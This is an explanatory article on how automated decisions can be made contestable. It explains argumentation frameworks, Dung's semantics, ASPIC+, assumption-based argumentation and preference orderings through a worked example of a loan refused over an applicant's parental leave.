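# Contestable automated decisions: argumentation frameworks and preference models

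## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

Banks, employers and public agencies increasingly use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that an official then approves. A decision system is contestable if people can dispute its decisions on stated grounds and have them changed if the grounds hold. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and the Australian government made contestability one of eight core principles in its AI ethics framework. Both documents give little guidance on how to build a contestable system. Computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, offers one technical approach, in which the system stores its reasons as arguments, records which arguments conflict, and settles the conflicts by an explicit ranking.

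Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her employment record shows a career break, which she took as parental leave. The bank's automated system treats career breaks as a sign of risk and refuses the loan. Her case involves three arguments. INCOME is the argument that she should get the loan because her income is steady. BREAK is the argument that she should not get it because of the gap in her employment. LEAVE is an argument against BREAK, that parental leave is an ordinary interruption and a poor guide to whether she will repay.

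An argument, in this sense, is a claim together with a reason to accept it, and an attack is a conflict directed at an argument. BREAK attacks INCOME, since a gap in employment casts doubt on whether her present earnings will last. LEAVE attacks BREAK. A set of arguments together with a record of which attack which is an argumentation framework. If every attack counts, nothing stands against LEAVE, so LEAVE disposes of BREAK and INCOME is again free to support the loan. (Several formal rules exist for reaching such verdicts, and they do not always agree.)

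However, an attack does not always succeed. A preference ordering is an explicit ranking of values, rules, criteria or options, and a system can use one to disregard an attack by a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one. An attack that still counts after the system applies the ranking is called a defeat. If the bank ranks unbroken employment above fairness to parents, LEAVE attacks BREAK without defeating it, and the refusal stands. The bank accepts every fact the applicant has put forward, so her disagreement is with the ranking.

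### Explanation, recourse and contestation

The bank's letter might include an explanation, such as that the bank refused her because of the career break. The bank might also advise her to work without interruption for two more years and apply again. Computer scientists call such advice recourse. It tells a person what she could change about herself to get a different decision later, on the assumption that the present decision is correct. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe a toolkit that produces a "flipset", a list of changes a person could make to flip a model's prediction. In law, however, recourse means righting a wrong, and Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, use the word for the power to dispute an outcome. A promise of "recourse" can therefore mean nearly opposite things depending on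 who makes it.

For someone with heavy debts, advice on how to qualify next time may be exactly what they need. For the applicant, accepting that advice would mean conceding the point at issue, because it treats her leave as a defect she must wait out. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by how each relates to what the bank is trying to predict, which is whether she would repay. Recourse is based on the assumption that the bank has judged her correctly, and is meant to change both her prospects of repaying and the decision. Contestation is based on the claim that she would have repaid all along, and is meant to bring the decision into line with that.

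*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative and directed at a future decision, and contestation as adversarial and directed at a past one. A bank loses nothing by helping a customer qualify next year, but if it helps her find its error, it may lose her trust or face a liability claim. The two also require different information, since recourse relies on features a person can change, while a challenge often depends on features she cannot change, such as race or age. Parental leave does not fit neatly into either category, because the applicant cannot undo the leave she took but could forgo it next time. Advice to avoid further breaks would push her to do so.

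Moreira and colleagues distinguish between understanding a decision and acting on it, since a person may understand a decision perfectly well and have no means of changing it. An explanation can serve either purpose, or neither.

### What a challenge can target

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, give an example of a loan decision based on three rules. An applicant who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get the loan, and all others are refused. The rules don't account for why a break happened, an omission that a parent who took a break for childcare would want to expose. Leofante and colleagues distinguish challenges to the output, to the reasoning that produced it in a particular case, and to the model as a whole.

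To challenge the output, the applicant only has to object to the refusal. She does not need to know how the system reached it, and Leofante and colleagues accept that an explanation is not strictly necessary here. But an objection alone gives the bank little to respond to. Once she learns that her career break was decisive, she can send evidence about it. Leofante and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employer had encouraged career breaks for training.

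A challenge to the reasoning objects to particular steps. The applicant would object to the step from her career break to the finding that she was not continuously employed, and to the step from that finding to the refusal. To do this, she needs an explanation that shows those steps. Many popular explanation methods only score the inputs, so she would learn that the break counted heavily against her, but nothing about the definition of continuous employment that made it count. If she knows the definition, she can make the stronger complaint that it penalises people who take parental leave.

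Someone who challenges the whole model disputes a rule without reference to any one applicant. They might deny, for instance, that continuous employment is a sensible test for lending at all. They need not be a customer. Leofante and colleagues imagine a bank manager or a regulator who inspects the rules and notices that the strict definition of continuous employment may be biased. A local challenge changes only one case, so if the bank merely overrides the result for this applicant, the same rule will apply to the next parent. A global challenge changes the shared reasoning and therefore later cases too.

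This scheme leaves out errors in the input data. Leofante and colleagues call challenges to such errors trivial because correcting a record doesn't require changing the model. That may be true for the engineer, but such a challenge is hardly trivial for a person with a false default on file. Freiesleben and colleagues count incorrect data among the main kinds of evidence that warrant reversing a decision. The applicant's problem is slightly different, because her record is accurate but omits the reason for the break.

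### What a contestable system needs

Leofante and colleagues argue that, whatever is being contested, a contestable system depends on explanations, grounds given by the challenger, interaction between the two sides, and redress.

They want explanations to be faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports the process that produced the decision. If the letter gives the applicant's career break as the reason when the model in fact used her postcode, she will collect documents about her leave and win an argument that has no bearing on the result. They also prefer methods that give similar people similar explanations.

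Grounds are the reasons and evidence that the challenger brings. The applicant can offer her employer's confirmation that the break was parental leave and argue that such leave does not indicate risk. The bank could accept the document and still reject her claim about risk. Huang and Grote point out that the decision subject (the person about whom the decision is made) bears the burden of finding an error in an individual decision, while developers and the institutions that use a model bear that of showing that it is reliable in general.

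Interaction matters because one exchange is seldom enough. The applicant may need to ask what the bank counts as a break, and the bank may need the dates of her leave before it can answer. Leofante and colleagues object that explanations designed for recourse are "one-shot", because they allow no follow-up questions, and shallow, because they don't show any of the steps behind the output. In their proposal, the exchange can use ordinary language or a structured format, and the challenger can be a second automated system.

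Redress is the correction of a decision, or of the system behind it, after a successful challenge. In the loan case, Leofante and colleagues would revise the definition of continuous employment to allow breaks for training or parental leave. A model that learned its behaviour from data may have no such rule to edit, so redress may require training the model further. Their notion of redress is technical, and affected people may want more, since correcting the rule would not return a house that the applicant lost while she waited. Some of the organisations whose views Lyons and colleagues studied asked for compensation or for the reversal of a decision's effects.

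Leofante and colleagues claim that computational argumentation is "ideally suited" to supply all four. They base this claim on separate lines of existing research. Researchers have represented random forests and neural networks as structures of arguments and drawn explanations from them. Others have studied how to revise an argumentation framework, or how its conclusions change when someone adds an argument. Still others have designed dialogue protocols, some of which represent both sides as argumentation frameworks. The approach is attractive for the applicant because LEAVE has the same form as the bank's reasons and can be added to the framework as another argument.

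The claim is stronger than the evidence for it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* is a position paper from a single research group and does not test its approach against rival methods. Leofante and colleagues allow that formal verification and logic-based explanation could support some of the same functions. They also admit that combining the pieces into an end-to-end contestable system still required considerable engineering, including work on argumentation solvers that run at large scale.

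Progress since then has been uneven. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) also proposed using formal argumentation, set out as a dialogue, to formulate challenges, and noted that little work explicitly addressed contesting AI decisions. A more concrete result came in March 2026, when *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* introduced ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and allows challenges to its general reasoning as well as to single cases. Its developers reported competitive performance but left user studies to future work. In the same month, *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* described such systems as not yet fully realised. In August, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, still presented argumentation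 for contestable decision support as a long-term research agenda.

With their tool Algocate, Henin and Le Métayer sought to let people contest decisions by reference to norms and justifications. Freiesleben and colleagues judge it hard to use in practice, because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of arguments by strength. A lender that relies on ranked arguments would face a version of the same problem, and engineering alone will not remove it. Somebody must write down, before the applicant appears, whether unbroken employment outranks fairness to parents. This is a burden on the bank, but the written ranking also gives the applicant something definite to dispute.

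### Broad and narrow definitions

So far, "contest" has meant roughly what Leofante and colleagues mean by it, but researchers do not agree on its scope. In 2019, people and organisations responded to the Australian government's draft ethics framework. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on contestability or remedies, and found no consensus on what contestability is. Some respondents treated it as a principle in its own right and others as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. They did see it as a protection for individuals, and most pictured something close to the existing ways of appealing against human decisions. Several also wanted people to be able to challenge the training data, features and decision rules, while others doubted that an individual could manage this alone.

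Broad definitions cover the design of the system and the people who control it. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) argued that the means of contesting a decision should be required at each stage of a system's life. Lyons and colleagues report that he recommended involving a representative sample of stakeholders in the design, which should reduce the need for later challenges. He wanted users and third parties, at a minimum, to be able to obtain effective human intervention in a given decision, according to a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021). Sarra's *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) warned against reducing the right to contest to human intervention or to general opposition to an outcome.

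Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, define contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, and as establishing a "procedural relationship" between decision subjects and the humans who control the system. The definition comes from their earlier design framework. On this view, the bank owes the applicant more than a corrected output. It needs people who can hear her and answer her, and it should have given parents a chance to object while it was still choosing its definition of continuous employment.

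Such accounts do not settle which challenges ought to succeed. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had validated their framework and that it lacked guidance and examples for practitioners. A formal treatment does not necessarily help. One part of Moreira and colleagues' definition, which is also broad, requires that every stakeholder have at least one case in which an available challenge succeeds, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system. This requirement is weak, because a bank could meet it by upholding a single complaint from each stakeholder, regardless of merit. Their overall measure also includes the success rate of the stakeholder who fares worst, which would reward a bank for granting appeals whether or not they were sound.

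Two papers from 2026 narrow the term sharply. For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable when the person it concerns receives information that would support a demand to have it revoked. They use "revoked" to cover several remedies, including a review or a rerun of the procedure, and the information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. They assume for simplicity that no human takes part in the original decision. They have a good reason to define the term so narrowly, which is that the information showing a model is fit for use on a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to know about her own case. A regulator could not judge whether the bank's model works from the applicant's proof of leave, and accuracy statistics for the model would not help her much.

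Freiesleben and colleagues also consider only the reversal of individual decisions, and they judge each decision by the decision maker's own standards. If the bank's principle is to lend to people who will repay, and the applicant would have repaid, then the refusal is wrong on the bank's own terms. (What evidence could show this is a separate and harder question.) They expressly set aside challenges to the principle itself, but the applicant might want to make one. If the bank's data showed slightly more defaults among parents who had taken leave, she could accept the figures and still hold that a lender ought not to count parental leave against anyone. Their definition excludes that objection.

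The narrow accounts also leave out the system's design, and with it most harms that appear only across a group. Respondents to the Australian consultation noted that bias is hard for any one person to see. Huang and Grote's standard has a further gap for the applicant, since a bank could give her enough information to trigger a review, then apply the same definition of continuous employment and refuse her again.

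Leofante and colleagues stand somewhere between these positions. Their account covers the whole model, which the narrow definitions exclude, and requires that a successful challenge change something, which a procedural relationship alone does not guarantee. It also has the system itself assess the challenger's grounds, a task that some of the Australian respondents wanted to keep for a person. Whether LEAVE prevails then depends on the rule the system uses to work out which arguments stand.

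## How do conflicting arguments become a decision?

Most formal rules for working out which arguments stand go back to the theory in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set out to give a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He illustrates it with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising his own government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. If the first then calls the second's government a terrorist government, he has justified his own side's refusal, and the blame stays with the second's side unless someone answers him.

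*An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) divides this kind of reasoning into three steps. A system builds arguments from its knowledge base and records the attacks between them, then determines which arguments to accept, and finally identifies the conclusions that the accepted arguments support. Dung's theory covers the middle step and is the easiest place to start, because it does not depend on the content of the arguments.

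### Which arguments can stand together

One can draw an argumentation framework as a diagram, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Such a set represents a position that someone could defend against every objection in the framework.

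Researchers call a rule for accepting arguments a semantics, and a set of arguments that the rule accepts together an extension. Dung defined several kinds:

- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing new appears.

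Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension. Some frameworks have no stable extension.

Baroni and colleagues also describe these ideas with labels, which are easier to apply by hand. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are *out*, and *out* if at least one of its attackers is *in*. If neither condition holds, it is *undecided*. The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts by labelling every unattacked argument *in* and everything those arguments attack *out*. Each later round finds the remaining arguments whose attackers are all *out*, labels them *in*, and labels whatever they attack *out*. The procedure stops when a round changes nothing. Any argument still without a label is *undecided*, and the arguments labelled *in* form the grounded extension.

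### The loan case, step by step

So far, only BREAK has attacked INCOME. From here on, each attacks the other, because they support opposite decisions. If only BREAK attacked INCOME and there were no other arguments, BREAK would win.

When INCOME and BREAK are the only arguments, each attacks the other, so the labelling has no unattacked argument to start from. Both are undecided and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {INCOME} and {BREAK}, since each argument defends itself against the other. Dung found the same pattern in the well-known example of Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican.

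When the extension is empty, the bank still needs a rule for deciding the application, and Dung's definitions do not include one. If the bank lends only when INCOME is in the grounded extension, it refuses undecided applications, even though BREAK is not in the extension either. A letter that gave the career break as a sufficient reason for refusing would then be misleading.

Suppose the applicant now puts forward LEAVE, which attacks BREAK. Nothing attacks LEAVE, so it is in. BREAK is therefore out, and INCOME is in because its only attacker is out. The grounded extension is {LEAVE, INCOME}, which is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. The arguments in Dung's example of a quarrel about negotiations have the same pattern.

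The bank replies that she has sent no evidence that her break was parental leave, and that it does not act on an applicant's word alone. This argument, NO-PROOF, attacks LEAVE. Since nothing attacks NO-PROOF, it is in and LEAVE is out, so INCOME and BREAK are deadlocked again. The bank has defeated her answer without showing that the career break justifies a refusal, but under the lending policy just described, that is enough to refuse her again.

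She then sends her employer's certificate of parental leave, which adds the argument CERTIFICATE, an attack on NO-PROOF. In the first round of labelling, CERTIFICATE is in and NO-PROOF is out. The only attacker of LEAVE is then out, so in the second round LEAVE is in and BREAK is out. In the third round, INCOME is in. In Dung's notation, F(∅) = {CERTIFICATE}, a second application of F adds LEAVE, a third adds INCOME, and a fourth adds nothing.

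| Latest argument | In | Out | Undecided | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCOME and BREAK only | none | none | INCOME, BREAK | {INCOME} and {BREAK} |
| LEAVE | LEAVE, INCOME | BREAK | none | {LEAVE, INCOME} |
| NO-PROOF | NO-PROOF | LEAVE | INCOME, BREAK | {NO-PROOF, INCOME} and {NO-PROOF, BREAK} |
| CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE, LEAVE, INCOME | NO-PROOF, BREAK | none | {CERTIFICATE, LEAVE, INCOME} |

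In each challenge, someone added an argument and its attacks, and the system recomputed the status of every argument. LEAVE went from accepted to rejected and back again, although nobody changed its content or its target. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can overturn earlier conclusions as well as add to them.

An added argument changes the outcome only if it attacks in the right place. Suppose that the applicant had answered NO-PROOF with a second reason for the loan, that she has never missed a rent payment. This argument, RENT, would stand in the same relation to BREAK as INCOME does, each attacking the other. The grounded extension would still be {NO-PROOF}, with INCOME, RENT and BREAK all undecided. Two good reasons do no more than one here, because Dung's framework neither counts nor weighs them. (Systems that give arguments numerical strengths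 can behave differently.)

An argument can prevail even if it is false. CERTIFICATE prevails because nobody has attacked it, and a forged certificate would also prevail until somebody questioned it.

### Inside an argument

If BREAK is only a point in a diagram, the applicant cannot object to any particular part of it. Structured argumentation makes the parts visible by building arguments from premises and rules. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) explains one such approach, which grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007.

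In ASPIC+, every premise is open to doubt unless it is an axiom. Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A defeasible rule creates only a presumption, as when a witness says he saw John in the park. An argument can chain many steps, and an attack on an early step also counts against every later step that depends on it.

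The argument BREAK might start from the premise that the applicant's record shows a gap in employment. One defeasible rule leads from the gap to a high risk of default, and another leads from high risk to refusal. In ASPIC+, one argument can attack another's premise, conclusion or inference.

Undermining an argument means attacking one of its premises. If the record were wrong and the applicant had worked throughout, she would attack BREAK this way. Rebutting an argument means arguing for the opposite of a conclusion it reached through a defeasible rule. INCOME and BREAK rebut each other, because INCOME concludes that the bank should lend and BREAK concludes that it should not.

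To undercut an argument is to deny that its premise supports its conclusion in this case, without disputing the premise or arguing for the opposite conclusion. In Modgil and Prakken's example, John is suspected of a robbery in Holland Park, and his friend Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam that morning. Their friendship removes the reason for relying on Jan's word, but it does not show that John was in London. LEAVE is most naturally an undercutter too, since it does not dispute the gap, only that a gap of this sort is a sign of risk.

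How the bank records the objection affects the result. If it treated LEAVE as a rebuttal, an argument that the applicant is not a high risk, BREAK would attack LEAVE in return, because BREAK includes the conclusion that she is a high risk. Without a ranking to separate them, INCOME, BREAK and LEAVE would all be undecided. BREAK would not attack LEAVE in return if LEAVE were recorded as an undercutter. In ASPIC+, a preference for the argument under attack can cancel an undermining or a rebutting attack but never an undercutting one. A bank that ranked unbroken employment above fairness to parents could therefore use that ranking against LEAVE only if it had not recorded LEAVE as an undercutter.

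Strict rules and axioms cannot be attacked. Modgil and Prakken reason that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must also accept its conclusion, so any fault must lie in the premises. This reasoning is sound, but it can limit what people are able to contest, because ASPIC+ leaves the choice of strict rules to whoever builds the system. Strict rules can state definitions, such as that bachelors are not married. A bank could likewise make it a strict rule that a person with a career break is not continuously employed. The applicant could then dispute whether she had a break, and perhaps whether continuous employment matters, but she could not attack the definition itself.

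Badly chosen rules can also make a system accept contradictory conclusions. In another of Modgil and Prakken's examples, a man's ring suggests that he is married, and his fondness for parties suggests that he is a bachelor. Suppose a system has the strict rule that married people are not bachelors, lacks the reverse rule that bachelors are not married, and ranks the evidence from the parties above the evidence from the ring. It will accept both that he is a bachelor and that he is not. Adding the reverse rule removes the contradiction. A lender would need to choose its rules with the same care to avoid accepting arguments both for and against the same loan.

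Toni (2014), in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, presents a sparer alternative, with one kind of rule and one kind of attack. Every weak point in an argument is an assumption, and every assumption has a contrary. One argument attacks another by establishing the contrary of one of its assumptions. To open the bank's inference to challenge, a designer would build an assumption into the rule:

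high risk ← gap in employment, this gap signals risk

The contrary of "this gap signals risk" could be "this gap is an ordinary interruption". LEAVE would then be an argument whose conclusion is that contrary.

An argument that rests on no assumptions cannot be attacked, so here too the designer determines what people can dispute. Toni advises writing anything arguable as an assumption and everything else as a fact, but a bank and its customers may well disagree about what is arguable.

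### Finding where to object

Few loan applicants will know whether their complaint is an undercutter, but argument schemes offer a more familiar way to challenge a decision. A scheme is a common pattern of everyday reasoning, with critical questions that test any use of it. The philosopher Douglas Walton described a scheme for relying on the word of someone in a position to know. If the bank relied on a statement from the applicant's employer, she could ask whether the employer was in a position to know about her break, whether it really made the statement, and whether there was reason not to believe it.

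Modgil and Prakken propose treating each scheme as a defeasible rule and each question as a pointer to a counterargument. Doubts about whether the employer knew or what it said would undermine a premise, while doubts about the employer's credibility would undercut the inference.

A bank could attach similar questions to BREAK and print them in its refusal letter: Is the gap in your record real? Do gaps in employment predict missed payments? Does anything about your gap make it a poor predictor? The applicant would recognise her own objection in the last question, and the framework would already have a place for her answer.

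However, on this approach a question doesn't count as an objection until the challenger supplies the counterargument it points to. That is easy enough when the counterargument is a certificate, but much harder when the question is whether gaps predict missed payments, because only the bank has the repayment figures.

### Dispute trees

Arguments and attacks can also explain an outcome after the system has reached it. Toni describes procedures that work like a game between two imaginary players, a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts forward an argument for a claim, and the opponent attacks it. The proponent must answer every attack, and the opponent may attack the answers. If the proponent succeeds, the procedure returns the assumptions the proponent relied on and those it overturned. One version also returns the whole exchange as a tree. In the loan case, the tree can be a single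 line in which the proponent opens with INCOME, the opponent replies with BREAK, and LEAVE, NO-PROOF and CERTIFICATE follow in turn.

Leofante and colleagues list such dispute trees among the natural forms of explanation that argumentation provides. A tree would have been most useful to the applicant before she sent the certificate, because the line would then have ended with NO-PROOF and she would have seen which argument she had to answer.

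A refusal is harder to explain this way than an approval. The procedures give a full tree for a successful defence, but Toni notes that a failed attempt does not prove that no defence exists, because the proponent may have chosen the wrong reply. A bank would have to rule out the other possible replies before telling an applicant that nothing on file counters the case against her.

A successful tree shows only one sufficient defence. When the aim is to show that INCOME belongs to an admissible set, the proponent may answer BREAK with INCOME itself, since INCOME attacks BREAK. The tree would then be complete without mentioning parental leave. The rules for the grounded extension do not allow this circular defence, so the proponent has to use LEAVE. Two systems could therefore approve the same loan but give different explanations.

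### Where the method falls short

The choice of semantics can also change the decision, even when everyone agrees on the arguments and the attacks. Baroni and colleagues review eight semantics. Suppose the employer's records show the applicant on parental leave during her break, while a public register shows her on a training course. Each record is an argument against the other. Either would be an innocent reason for the break, so both records attack BREAK. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. There are two preferred extensions, one for each record, and INCOME belongs to both.

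A bank that accepts whatever holds in every preferred extension would lend to her, while one that uses the grounded extension would leave her case undecided. Researchers call this pattern floating acceptance, and either answer is defensible. BREAK fails whichever record is right, which supports granting the loan, but the contradiction may be a sign that neither record is reliable. If an applicant can dispute the bank's arguments but not its semantics, she could lose a case that another lender would decide in her favour on the same arguments.

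If three arguments attack one another in a circle and there are no others, no stable extension exists, so a system that relies on stable extensions has no answer. Many researchers in AI and logic programming concluded that the stored knowledge must contain a bug in such cases. Dung disagreed, and argued that some meaningful problems have no stable solution.

The semantics also affects how long the computation takes. The grounded labelling can be computed quickly, because every round except the last labels at least one new argument, so there is at most one more round than there are arguments. There can be far more preferred extensions than arguments. Twenty separate pairs of arguments, each deadlocked like INCOME and BREAK, produce 2²⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a million. A program does not always have to list them all, but deciding whether a given argument belongs to at least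 one of them is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Deciding whether the argument belongs to all of them is thought to be even harder.

Assumption-based argumentation can also be computationally demanding. Toni reports that this is true of frameworks whose rules can derive assumptions as well as use them, and that the procedures available in 2014 did not handle such frameworks. Generating every possible argument in advance can also produce very large sets, mostly irrelevant to the claim at issue, so the dispute procedures build arguments only as needed. These difficulties would not affect a bank with five arguments on file, but they could matter for a system that has to reconsider a large body of shared rules after each challenge.

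A more serious limit for the applicant is that an objection has no effect unless someone has encoded it. Toni calls the contrary of an assumption a "handle" for disagreement, but a handle alone does not produce an attack. In her example, a system concludes that Socrates is mortal because he is human and, by assumption, has no super powers. The contrary is that he does have them. Until somebody writes a rule by which a person could count as having super powers, no argument can reach that contrary, and the conclusion stands. Likewise, if the bank has written no rule by which parental leave makes a gap an ordinary interruption, the applicant's letter will not change the result, however good its reasons.

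People have to write such rules by hand, a problem long known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, although Toni mentions work that extracts frameworks automatically from tables of clinical trials. In the loan case, someone at the bank would have to read the applicant's letter, decide that it contained an argument, and record what that argument attacks. If that person entered her parental leave as one more reason in favour of the loan, it would help her no more than RENT did, and her case would stay undecided.

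## How do preference orderings decide which objections succeed?

Suppose the bank has recorded LEAVE as an attack on BREAK and has accepted the employer's certificate. If every attack counted, the applicant would now get her loan. But a ranking determines which attacks count, so the bank may still refuse her.

Amgoud and Cayrol, in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (1998), added a ranking of arguments to Dung's theory. A defeats B if A attacks B and B does not rank strictly above A, and Dung's definitions then apply only to the defeats. Their examples rank arguments by certainty, so an argument ranks only as high as the least certain belief it uses.

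People who agree about the facts may still disagree about what matters. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* describes two people debating income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because enterprise deserves its reward. Neither will withdraw because they rank equality and enterprise differently. In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and an audience is an ordering of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so it always succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

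### The loan case under different rankings

Let BREAK promote prudence, INCOME access to credit, and LEAVE equal treatment. As before, INCOME and BREAK attack each other, and LEAVE attacks BREAK.

If the bank ranks prudence first, then equal treatment, then access, the attacks on BREAK by LEAVE and INCOME both fail because BREAK promotes a higher value than either. BREAK's attack on INCOME succeeds, so INCOME is rejected and the bank refuses the loan. If the bank ranks equal treatment first and prudence second, LEAVE defeats BREAK, INCOME has no undefeated attacker, and the bank lends.

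Three values can be ranked in six ways. The bank refuses under the two orderings that put prudence first and lends under the other four. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ordering, and subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under only some. LEAVE is objectively acceptable because nothing attacks it, while INCOME is only subjectively acceptable. The bank can therefore accept the applicant's argument about parental leave under every ordering and still refuse her the loan under some.

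Another certificate would not help her, since the bank already believes the first one. She has to dispute the ranking or find an objection that does not depend on it. One such objection is that people who have taken parental leave repay as reliably as anyone else, so counting the leave against them makes the bank's risk estimates less accurate. This argument promotes prudence, the same value as BREAK, so it defeats BREAK under all six orderings.

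Her success would then depend on how someone at the bank labelled the argument. If an employee labelled it as equal treatment because it concerns parents, it would fail wherever LEAVE fails. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives each argument one value. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) does the same for simplicity, but many real objections promote more than one value. A person contesting a decision needs to be able to dispute the labels as well as the ranking.

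### Accepting an argument and its attacker

When prudence is ranked first, the system accepts both LEAVE and BREAK, although one attacks the other. Dung required an extension to be free of conflict, but deleting the attack removed the record that these two arguments conflict.

Bench-Capon's tax example suggests a defence of this result. Someone who favours equality can agree that it is right to reward enterprise, "but not at the expense of equality". The bank could likewise agree that it ought to treat parents fairly but maintain that prudence matters more in lending. It would accept two conflicting reasons and act on the one it considers weightier, as people commonly do.

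Deleting attacks from lower-ranked arguments does not work for disagreements about facts. *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) gives the example of an expert who says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it. A three-year-old replies that Stradivari did not make it. The expert's argument ranks higher, so the child's attack fails. But if the system only deletes the attack, it accepts both arguments, and so accepts both that Stradivari made the violin and that he did not.

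LEAVE can be read as a plea for fairness to parents, which is compatible with BREAK, or as a claim that parental leave is a poor predictor of repayment. The second reading contradicts the inference BREAK depends on, so a bank could not consistently accept both LEAVE and BREAK.

Amgoud and Vesic propose to reverse such an attack instead of deleting it. The expert's argument then attacks the child's, which preserves the conflict, and the system accepts only the expert's argument. In the loan case, BREAK would attack LEAVE. The bank would still refuse the loan, but it would now also reject LEAVE.

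As a result, the applicant could lose more than the loan. Suppose the bank also wants to cut her overdraft because of the career break. Its reason is administrative convenience, which it ranks below equal treatment. If the system only deletes failed attacks, LEAVE remains accepted and defeats the argument for cutting the overdraft. If the system reverses them, BREAK defeats LEAVE, and no accepted argument opposes the cut.

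*ABA+* (Čyras and Toni, 2016) builds attack reversal into assumption-based argumentation, where preferences rank assumptions instead of whole arguments. An attack reverses whenever it uses at least one assumption that ranks below the one it targets. In the paper's example, Zed hears Ann predict that the Dutch would vote to leave the European Union and Bob predict that they would vote to stay. Zed trusts Bob more, so Ann's attack on Bob rests on the lower-ranked assumption. It becomes an attack on Ann, and Zed accepts only Bob's prediction.

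Suppose LEAVE relies on the assumption that the applicant's letter is truthful, and the bank ranks this below its own assumption that the gap signals risk. Reversal would then make the bank give up its assumption that the letter is truthful merely because it is more confident in its view of career breaks, which seems a poor reason to doubt the letter. If LEAVE relied only on facts the bank had already accepted, such as the certificate, it would contain no assumption to rank, so its attack would succeed under any ordering.

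*Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, by Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, objects to reversal with an example. A parent forbids a child to watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes, and the child replies that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's arguments rank higher, reversal lets the parent win without answering, but the parent should have to find another reason. The paper therefore adds two rules. Under the first, a one-way attack always stands, and preferences settle only mutual attacks. The second keeps the original attack and adds its reverse.

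The four rules give different results in the loan case, even with the same arguments and the same ranking of prudence, then equal treatment, then access:

| Treatment of LEAVE's attack on BREAK | Grounded extension | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | LEAVE, BREAK | refused |
| Reverse it | BREAK | refused |
| Let it stand | LEAVE, INCOME | granted |
| Keep it and add the reverse | none | undecided |

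Even if a bank published its entire ranking, the applicant could not predict its decision without knowing which of these rules it used.

Kaci and colleagues compare the rules against six principles. Deletion violates the principle that no extension should contain both an argument and its attacker. Reversal violates another, that adding preferences should never shrink the set of arguments common to all extensions. Letting one-way attacks stand satisfies both under the grounded semantics, though they acknowledge that it may seem unnatural for a lower-ranked argument to win.

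That rule would make a large difference to the applicant. *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (2026) examines when a preference ordering could produce a given outcome. It proves that where preferences affect only mutual attacks, an ordering can produce only labellings that were already consistent with the attacks without preferences. The ranking can settle a deadlock between INCOME and BREAK, but once LEAVE is on file and unanswered, no ranking can produce a refusal.

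### Objections that no ranking can silence

In ASPIC+, the bank's ranking can cancel LEAVE as a rebuttal but never as an undercutter, an attack on the inference itself. Modgil and Prakken (2018) explain why in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*. A rebuttal arises when there are reasons for and against a conclusion, and a preference ordering is needed to decide which reasons are better. An undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference in this case. In an example they take from the philosopher John Pollock, an object looks red, but a red light is shining on it. Its appearance is then no reason to think that it is red, and ranking the argument from appearance higher would not change that.

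The same reasoning applies if parental leave does not predict missed payments. In that case, even a bank that cares about prudence above everything else has no reason to be cautious about the gap.

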